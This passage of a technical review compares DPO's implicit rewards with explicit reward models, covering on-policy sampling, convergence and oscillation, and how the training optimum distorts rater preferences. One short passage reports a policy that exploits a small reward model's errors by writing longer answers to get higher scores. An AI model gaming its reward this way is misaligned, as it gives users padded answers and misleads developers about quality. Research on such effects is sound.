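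The UltraFeedback results fit less well. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about 6.5 points, while translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. Most of the gap between the two was already present on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that held-out responses also differ in wording from the training responses. The implicit reward may also need more training examples to catch up. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found a gap of only 2.7 points for Gemma-2B on held-out pairs.

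When both the subject and the wording changed, the implicit reward often did better than the explicit reward model. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 22 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics problems and 8 points higher on its code problems. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

They also tested two other explanations with Llama 3.1 8B. Giving the explicit reward the average representation of all tokens in the response, instead of the last token's, did not remove the gap. Neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward. A third type of judge rates a response by the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. It scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases. A reward based on token probabilities can therefore be robust, and the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from using the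 probabilities of the response's own tokens.

### Equivalence when the model classes match

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. It first proves that there should be no gap if the available reward models are exactly the functions log π(y|x) for the policies π that developers can train. Fitting a reward model to the labels then gives log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that fits the labels best. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy. The solution is proportional to e^(log π̂), which equals π̂, the same policy that direct fitting would have found.

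A second version of the theorem includes a reference model and covers DPO. It requires the policy class to contain the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies. Neither version depends on the number of pairs or which responses they cover, but both assume exact optimisation.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for where this equivalence fails in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the explicit reward model from the same checkpoint and training both on the same preference pairs. For the two-stage route they used online DPO, with the reward model ranking 25 summaries per post. Online DPO produced better summaries than ordinary DPO trained on the original pairs.

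Several explanations do not account for the whole difference. Both routes used the same optimiser and penalty for diverging from the reference model. Fresh summaries add no new human judgements, because the reward model that labels them learned from the original pairs. Labelling summaries for additional posts almost tripled the training set but barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier. The reward model also did not need a wider range of data than the policy, since online DPO still improved a DPO policy when all the original summaries came from a single model.

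However, the explicit reward was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by summed log-probabilities without a reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. The same order emerged as N increased in best-of-N selection, where the reward is used to pick the best of N samples. Swamy and colleagues point out that better generalisation to new samples cannot be the root cause, because the explicit reward already does better on familiar ones.

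### Whether judging is easier to learn than generating

Their preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. A sudoku solution, for example, is much easier to check than to find. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, an explicit reward model can learn a simple reward function from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The best policy can be complicated even when the reward is simple, as Shi and colleagues also pointed out.

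Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They predicted that the advantage of the two-stage route would disappear when judging is as hard as generating. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point with two-word summaries, and vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person.

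Both results match the prediction, but each could have another explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for different wording, so a reward that relies on surface cues should do less harm. For ROUGE-L, the reward model doesn't take the human summary as input, so it may have learned too little to help any policy.

Razin and colleagues object that an implicit reward can rank answers well even when its policy can't generate good ones. They prove that the implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still answer correctly only about once in 45,000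 attempts.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. On new graphs, Pythia-1B distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy using the implicit reward and 98.0% using the explicit one. The same model generated no valid cycles. They conclude that the generation–verification gap does not explain the difference in accuracy, although they accept that it may contribute to differences between the trained policies.

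This refutes the simple version of the argument, in which an implicit reward must learn to generate answers before it can judge them. The implicit reward could still be harder to learn on other tasks. When correct answers are extremely rare, the policy's early token probabilities hardly need to change, and the network can wait until an answer is nearly complete to distinguish good from bad. Good summaries are common, so a policy that writes them has to account for the quality of possible continuations from the first words. Both accounts could also be true, since an implicit reward could depend too much on wording and also have a more complicated function to learn.

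### Where implicit rewards work well

Implicit rewards perform best when scoring samples similar to their training data. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained several rewards on mathematics solutions from a fine-tuned model. They used each reward to choose among new solutions from that model, and to find errors in solutions with a different format. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions and the average F1 score for finding errors. "Prefix" is their own reward, described below.

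| Model | Choosing, DPO | Choosing, explicit | Choosing, prefix | Finding errors, DPO | Finding errors, explicit | Finding errors, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

DPO's implicit reward was within a point of the explicit one at choosing solutions but fell behind on three of the four models at finding errors. Like DPO's reward, the prefix reward is a log-ratio between a trained model and a reference model. Gao and colleagues average it over the tokens written so far and train it, at every point in a solution, to predict whether the final answer will be correct. It was slightly better than the explicit reward at finding errors on three models and much better on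 the fourth. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also got useful scores for individual steps from log-ratios trained only on whether the final answer was right. These results support using the log-ratio as a reward, but not training it the way DPO does.

Implicit rewards can also label new preference data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO models score their own samples for further rounds of DPO, with a correction for length. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8% for every base model they tried.

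*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the implicit reward of a model trained on English preference data to judge answers in other languages. Its labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 66% of pairs when the instruction was in English, compared with 63% for an explicit reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data. The 3-point lead is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 pairs per language, each made up of the answers that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest. Agreement fell to 59% when the instruction was in the same language as the answer, and to 52% when the model first translated the answers into English. Even so, two rounds of training on the new labels raised the average win rate by 12.7%.

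Other researchers use the implicit reward to select training pairs, but disagree about which to keep. *SeRA* (2024) favours pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs with a small difference, because the model has more to learn from them.

### What a more accurate reward does for the policy

A better explicit reward model has no effect on DPO with fixed preference pairs, because the loss doesn't include it. To benefit from one, developers have to use it to label new responses, distil its scores into the policy or run reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on DPO's own implicit reward gains nothing in theory, because with the same β and reference model the optimum is the DPO policy itself. The gains from labelling new responses with the implicit reward must therefore come from something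 else, such as moving further from the original reference model or correcting for length.

Lin and colleagues compared the explicit and implicit rewards by using each to label new samples for training Gemma-2B. Ordinary DPO gave the model a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds on new samples raised this to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

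But accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to the policy that a reward will produce. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight reward models had accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the policies that PPO trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and policy performance was only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%.

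A policy can exploit a reward's errors even if they are rare in the test data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote longer answers to get higher scores, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Another reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward varies little across the policy's own responses, however accurate the reward is. For example, dividing every score by 100 leaves the accuracy unchanged but makes the reward's contribution to the gradient 100 times smaller. Explicit rewards may also have an advantage here. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found that the explicit rewards of the two responses differed by 1.01 standard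 deviations on average, and the implicit rewards by 0.81.

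## Whether training on fresh samples restores convergence

Labelling new responses may also bring DPO closer to its target. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which other models may have generated. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates a batch of responses, a rater or reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the batch. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Online DPO repeats this process every gradient step or every few steps. Data are on-policy if the policy being trained generated the responses. Developers choose whether each round keeps the original reference model or replaces it with the latest policy, and this choice changes the final policy.

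### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the value of fresh samples through coverage. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data. Global coverage holds with constant C if every policy π satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y.

Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant is never larger.

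Suppose training has learned a reward with mean squared error e on the reference model's responses. The policy is scored on its own responses, where the error can be larger if the policy is C times as likely as the reference model to produce them. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the optimal value of the RLHF objective by at most order C·√e, where C is the global constant. The same bound holds for RLHF with the local constant.

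RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most 2R, so the best policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the data and does not guarantee such a bound.

Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never generates. In the running example, let the reference model give A and B probability 1/2 each and C zero. At β = 1, the target gives A 0.27 and B 0.73. Suppose a policy instead gives A and B 0.905 times their target probabilities and C the remaining 0.095. The implicit rewards of A and B are then each 0.1 too low, so the mean squared error is only 0.01, and the difference between them is still exact. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference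 model is infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

The penalty is infinite only if the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. At a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the penalty would be about 11. The proposition also doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a policy, only that the policy is compatible with an accurate reward on the data. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model gave C an unbounded score, but developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

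For language models, both constants are enormous. Ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰ possibilities, and the global constant is at least that large because some policy puts all its probability on the rarest response. A policy with a KL divergence of just 1 could still put 0.9% on a response with reference probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so the local constant is about 10⁴⁸. By contrast, the exact RLHF optimum multiplies any reference probability by at most e^(2R/β). With R = 1, that limit is 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.1. The theorems therefore identify a real difference between the methods but do not predict its size.

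### Fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' HyPO, to give DPO the missing penalty. It computes the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate of Pythia 2.8B from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It raised the win rate of Pythia 1.4B from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's. When only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

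Like the penalty of Fisch and colleagues, this one rules out the worst minimisers but adds no evidence about unseen responses. When raters compare only A with B in the running example, a very small penalty selects the DPO minimiser that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.47 and 0.36, although the target gives C only 0.09.

### How many rounds on-policy DPO needs

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that when fresh responses are labelled, each round brings the policy closer to the target, so its next samples are more informative about the target.

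They measure coverage by features instead of probabilities. A policy covers the target with constant C if, in every direction of feature space, the target's responses vary at most C times as much as the policy's. The policy and the target can then produce quite different responses, as long as both sets of responses vary along the same directions.

The theorem assumes that

- preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and labels occur with the true probabilities
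- policies are log-linear, with probabilities proportional to π_ref · e^(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed feature vector and θ has length at most R
- this class contains the target, whose responses vary in every feature direction
- the coverage constant grows regularly with distance from the target.

Each round fits θ to the new batch alone and keeps the original reference model. If the policy starts the round at distance r from the target, its squared distance afterwards is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where n is the batch size and C(r) is the worst coverage constant within distance r. If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer, C(r) falls, and the next batch of the same size gives a smaller bound. After K rounds the distance is at most R·η^K, until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The shrinkage factor η can take any value below 1, but the required batch size grows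 like 1/η².

The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. Reducing the distance from 10 to 0.01 takes ten rounds if each one halves it. With batches 25 times as large, each round could cut the distance to a tenth, so three rounds would be enough.

To get within distance ε, offline learning needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about C(R)·log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs about 1,000,000 pairs and on-policy DPO about 46,000, ignoring constants and assuming βR is about 1. The constants are far too large for practical planning. With 100 features, the minimum batch in the theorem contains a further factor of at least 28 million.

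Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch comes from the starting model, so a model that almost never writes good responses needs about C(R) samples before it learns much. Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C(R) by drawing half of each batch from a fixed sampler that spreads comparisons over all feature directions, and they prove that two rounds are then enough. But constructing the sampler requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for long text.

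### Experiments with on-policy data

Earlier experiments had suggested that the starting model matters. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, rewarded models for response length and varied how often PPO drew new samples. Frequent sampling led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, but hardly mattered when the reward favoured responses of average length. The gap between frequent and infrequent sampling widened when they also skewed the preference data away from what the reference model wrote.

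In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage explanation more directly. They trained policies online and offline with the same IPO loss and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters. Online training did better on all four datasets.

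Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. Offline training now had the same responses and labels as online training, but on three datasets it did little better than before. On the fourth, conversations from Chatbot Arena, it nearly matched online training. They conclude that coverage alone doesn't explain the gap and that the order of the samples matters.

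This conclusion is weaker for DPO because the experiment used IPO, whose optimum depends on which responses are sampled even under Bradley–Terry. Shuffling therefore also changed the optimal policy. Limited model capacity could have a similar effect, because a shuffled dataset still gives weight to responses that the policy no longer generates.

Another of their results fits the coverage account well. When both responses in every pair came from the strong final policy of an online run, offline training improved the starting model only slightly. These pairs contain good answers but hardly any of the weaker ones the starting model writes, so the loss does little to make those weaker answers less likely.

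More recently, Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training using DPO itself. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model labelling two responses per prompt. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. When they trained Pythia 1.4B to summarise Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, whereas off-policy DPO got worse after its first epoch.

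For the summaries, off-policy DPO reused the pairs from the first round, so it had only a fifth as many distinct pairs as on-policy DPO. Some of the on-policy advantage may come from having more labels. A stricter test would give off-policy DPO as many new samples from the starting model. Win rates also don't measure distance to the target, so these runs support the use of fresh data but not the predicted number of rounds.

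### What happens when the reference model moves

In the theorem, the reference model never changes. If every round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the reward is applied again each time. Suppose each round reaches its optimum exactly. Starting from the original reference model, round one gives probabilities proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Round two multiplies these by e^(r/β) again, and after K rounds the policy is proportional to

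π_ref · e^(K·r/β).

This is the target policy for β/K, not for β. The table shows the running example with β = 1. The last two columns give the average true reward and the RLHF objective measured against the original reference model.

| Round | A | B | C | Log-odds of B over A | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
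| 2 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 2 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 4 | 1.98 | 0.98 |

The first round reaches the target. Each later round adds another 1 to the log-odds of B over A, and by round four the objective is lower than the untrained model's. The loss does not reflect this decline. If the three pairs stay equally common, it falls from 0.69 to 0.51 in every round, because each round's margins are relative to that round's own reference model.

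Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw because the policy moves away from the target distribution, although expected reward rises throughout and a developer who cares only about reward may welcome it. They tested REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward with a squared loss and updates its reference model every round. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A version that subtracts part of the reward the policy has already absorbed kept improving and reached 44.1%. The decline matches the prediction, but it is less than one point, and the REBEL runs also changed β between the early rounds.

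### Oscillation and collapse over repeated rounds

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen et al.) studies the same feedback without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It proves that DPO's population optimum is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if Bradley–Terry fits the preferences exactly. Otherwise, the optimum matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, but its predictions for individual pairs may still be wrong.

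Their model of repeated training has two settings, λ and α. In each round, a fraction λ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model in round t is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so it stays fixed at π_ref when α = 0 and equals the current policy when α = 1. Each round solves its DPO or IPO problem exactly.

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the three responses are sampled equally, each wins half its comparisons, so the uniform policy is a fixed point. Now suppose that β is 0.1, the original reference model is uniform, and the current policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Most comparisons involve A, and raters usually prefer C to A, so the next DPO optimum gives C a probability of 99.9%. Raters prefer B to C, so B becomes the most likely response in the following round, and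 A in the round after that. A real run might instead stay at C, because B's probability would be about one in a million and a finite batch would rarely include it.

For preferences of 1/2 + a around such a cycle, the uniform policy is unstable when the following exceeds 1:

| Method | Expression |
|---|---|
| IPO | α² + a²λ² / (3β²) |
| DPO | α² + 16a²λ² / (3β²) |

With a fixed reference model, fully on-policy data and 73% preferences, DPO is unstable for β below 0.53 and IPO for β below 0.13. If the reference model follows the policy completely, both are unstable at every β as long as some samples are on-policy.

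Chen and colleagues also prove conditions under which the rounds converge from any starting policy. For IPO it is enough that

α + (λ / 2β) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the matrix of win probabilities and the norm is its largest singular value after subtracting ½ from every entry. In the 73% cycle, with a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, this means β above 0.20.

The corresponding condition for DPO is

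α + λ / (β · m² · s) < 1.

Here m is the minimum probability that the fixed source guarantees for every response, equal to 1 − λ times the smallest probability in that source, and s is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that DPO could learn. If the fixed source has three equally likely responses and half the samples are on-policy, β must exceed 72. The instability result applies only when β is below 0.27, so the theorems do not settle whether every run converges for ordinary values of β above 0.27. With fully on-policy data, m is zero and the condition never holds.

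When preferences have a clear order, the policy collapses instead of oscillating. Chen and colleagues prove for both methods that the best response's probability tends to 1 if the reference model follows the policy completely (α = 1). If α is below 1, other responses keep some probability, which shrinks as 1/(β(1 − α)) grows.

Under Bradley–Terry, DPO's limit has a simple form. Each round keeps a fraction α of the accumulated log-odds and adds the reward difference divided by β, so the log-odds relative to the original reference model approach

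reward difference / (β(1 − α)).

The policy therefore converges to the target for β(1 − α). When α = 0.9, setting β to 1 gives the target for β = 0.1. With a fixed reference model, α is zero, so the policy stays at the intended target over repeated rounds.

Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. Of 7,497 sets, 118 contained preference cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order in which preferences grew stronger with distance in the ranking.

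In the cyclic sets, DPO oscillated more strongly when β was smaller or λ larger, while α had little effect on average. In the ordered sets, a smaller β was the main cause of concentration. More on-policy sampling slightly reduced concentration, contrary to the paper's general warning. The simulations don't show how often human preferences would make a real run oscillate, because they trained no language model and the cycles came from switching the quality between pairs.

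### Which plateaus fresh data remove

Fresh labelled pairs remove the loss's flat directions for responses that the policy writes reasonably often. If the policy starts answering C, raters see C and the loss gains a slope there. The loss stays flat for responses that the policy almost never writes, because fresh samples rarely include them. If a response has a probability of one in a billion, 100,000 samples have only a 0.01% chance of including it.

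Fresh samples can also correct for uneven comparison counts when the model can't express the reward. In the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues, comparing A and C ten times as often as the other pairs made B the least likely answer. When both responses are always sampled from the current policy, training settles at θ = −0.87, close to the best value of −1.00, and B's probability rises from 0.21 to 0.63. But Shi and colleagues showed that DPO can fall short of RLHF even on fresh pairs.

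Having only one label per pair is less of a problem if fresh samples come with independent votes on similar pairs, because the votes will sometimes disagree. But a judge model that always prefers B to A gives the same label in every round, so the loss still has no finite minimizer. Sampling labels from the reward model's win probabilities, or using soft labels, would avoid this.

Saturated pairs matter less when the policy keeps producing new pairs that it hasn't yet separated. Resetting the reference model to the current policy removes saturation at the start of a round, because every margin returns to zero, but it also changes the target policy. Neither fresh pairs nor a new reference helps in the dead zone at very small β, since every new pair starts with the same weak gradient.

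## Whether the optimum matches the preferences people hold

Suppose the labels occur in their true proportions, which rules out the degenerate solutions that come from single labels, and the policy reaches the target exactly. The target can still be far from the preferences that produced it. RLHF and DPO share this target, so both distort preferences in the same way.

### Sharpening by 1/β

The target's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the target's odds are the raters' odds raised to that power. The table shows how often the target then gives the more popular of the two responses.

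| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is usually set between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last two columns matter most in practice.

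In the running example, the target at β = 1 matches the raters' odds for every pair. At β = 0.1, C's probability falls to two in a billion, although 12% of raters prefer C to B.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call a policy "preference matching" if each response's probability is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all responses. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options, this probability is the share of raters who would pick that response from the full set. The target policy is preference matching at β = 1 if the reference model is uniform. The opposite extreme is preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. A better reward model would not prevent collapse, which can occur even with a perfect one.

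### How the reference model's bias enters

Setting β to 1 preserves the raters' split only if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer y₁, but the reference model gives y₂ nine times the probability of y₁. The target then produces y₁ only 14% of the time at β = 1, but 86% of the time at β = 0.1, because the smaller β amplifies the raters' preference enough to outweigh the reference model's higher probability for y₂. A β of about 0.16 would give 60%, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different value.

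Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove this bias. They also sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually favoured one of them almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible. The finding is weak evidence that the model ignores minority opinions, because many different texts can express the same opinion and the odds between two texts are a poor measure of how often the model expresses each view.

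Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. This explains sharpening better, because without the penalty the policy would always give the highest-reward response, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. But the policy does inherit the reference model's bias through the penalty, since the reference model appears nowhere else in the objective.

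### Raters who differ in kind

A 60:40 split in preferences can come from similar people who all waver, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first case. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the second as an instance of hidden context, which is anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was.

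They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. This follows because the fitted reward matches each response's average win rate, as noted earlier, and a higher reward always implies a higher win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for DPO's implicit reward, with the average taken over the responses sampled in the dataset.

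*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an option can beat every other option head-to-head and still not have the highest Borda count. If 51% of raters rank A above B above C and 49% rank B above C above A, then A wins both its comparisons, but B has the higher Borda count (0.75 against 0.51).

The optimum can also fail to favor the response with the highest average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, but a minority depends on this information. If 80% of users prefer the answer without grant information by one unit of reward, and 20% prefer the answer with it by eight units, the grant answer is better on average by 0.2 · 8 − 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 units.

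But the answer without grant information wins 0.8 · σ(1) + 0.2 · σ(−8) = 58.5% of comparisons, so DPO's implicit reward for it is higher by 0.34. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the policy leaves out the grant information 97% of the time. A policy that maximised average reward with the same KL penalty would include it 99.97% of the time.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

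Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of the 80% for the answer without the grant | 1 | 0.94 |
| Preference of the 20% for the answer with the grant | 8 | 3 |
| Win rate of the answer without the grant | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Better answer on average | with the grant, by 0.80 | without the grant, by 0.15 |

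Both populations produce the same anonymous labels, but their correct rankings differ. The logistic function is nearly flat at large differences, so someone who prefers the grant answer by three units chooses it 95% of the time, and someone who prefers it by eight units chooses it 99.97% of the time. The labels therefore lose most of the difference in intensity. An explicit reward model trained on them would have the same problem.

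Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for raters who always choose the response they like better. They also show that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average reward if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition fails when a response matters far more to some people than to others.

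### Reproducing the spread of preferences

One view is that developers should aim for a policy whose responses vary as much as people's preferences do. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the reference model gives the options equal probability and β = 0.1, the target policy would choose the most popular option 99.996% of the time.

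Matching also limits how much reward is lost when the learned ranking is wrong. In the first population, a policy at β = 1 still includes the grant information 42% of the time, which gets 0.33 of the available 0.8 units of average reward. At β = 0.1, the policy gets 0.025.

Some disagreement is only noise, which is an argument against matching it. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and note that much of this may be random error. When disagreement is noise, sharpening works like a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Even where opinions really differ, matching lowers the average reward. In the running example, the matching policy gets an average reward of 1.58, compared with almost 2 at β = 0.1.

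Xiao and colleagues derive the penalty that makes the optimum match the preferences. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, it has to be −log π(y|x), whose average is the policy's entropy. This penalty leaves out the reference model, which gives bad results for language. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. If only one in 10^20 made sense, the nonsensical responses would need rewards 46 units lower than the sensible ones even to keep their total probability to one half. In the experiment, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output (lower usually means more natural text) was about 2,344 with this penalty and about 7 with the usual one.

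The method therefore applies the entropy penalty only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. On Llama-2-7B, this lowered the divergence between the policy's pairwise odds and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the entropy of the responses fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so better matching by this measure did not bring more variety. The average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Complete responses almost never reach the thresholds used, which were at least 0.1, so the method must have applied the thresholds to single tokens, whereas the matching theorem is about complete responses.

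Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, is a direct modification of DPO. It uses separate coefficients for the two jobs that β does in the KL penalty, with α controlling the spread of the policy and β the pull of the reference model:

−log σ( α · log [π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − β · log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · e^(r/α), and α = β gives ordinary DPO. For a pair with a 60:40 split in favour of y₁, the optimum chooses y₁ this often:

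| Loss | Indifferent reference model | Reference model favours y₂ by 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

The new loss comes close to the raters' split in both cases. Like the DPO loss, it has no finite minimum on a pair with a single label.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models with both losses. Raising α increased the variety of responses with less loss of quality than sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature, which flattens each token's distribution separately. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, their method beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. Models trained with a higher α were also less overconfident on multiple-choice questions.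 But quality fell as α approached 1, the value that matches the raters' preferences, and the best settings were between that and ordinary DPO.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the reference model from the preference loss. For a tabular policy with full coverage, the only minimum of this loss is proportional to e^(r/α), so at α = 1 the optimum matches the preferences exactly, regardless of the reference model. A separate KL penalty on the policy's own samples limits drift outside the data but also moves the optimum away from an exact match.

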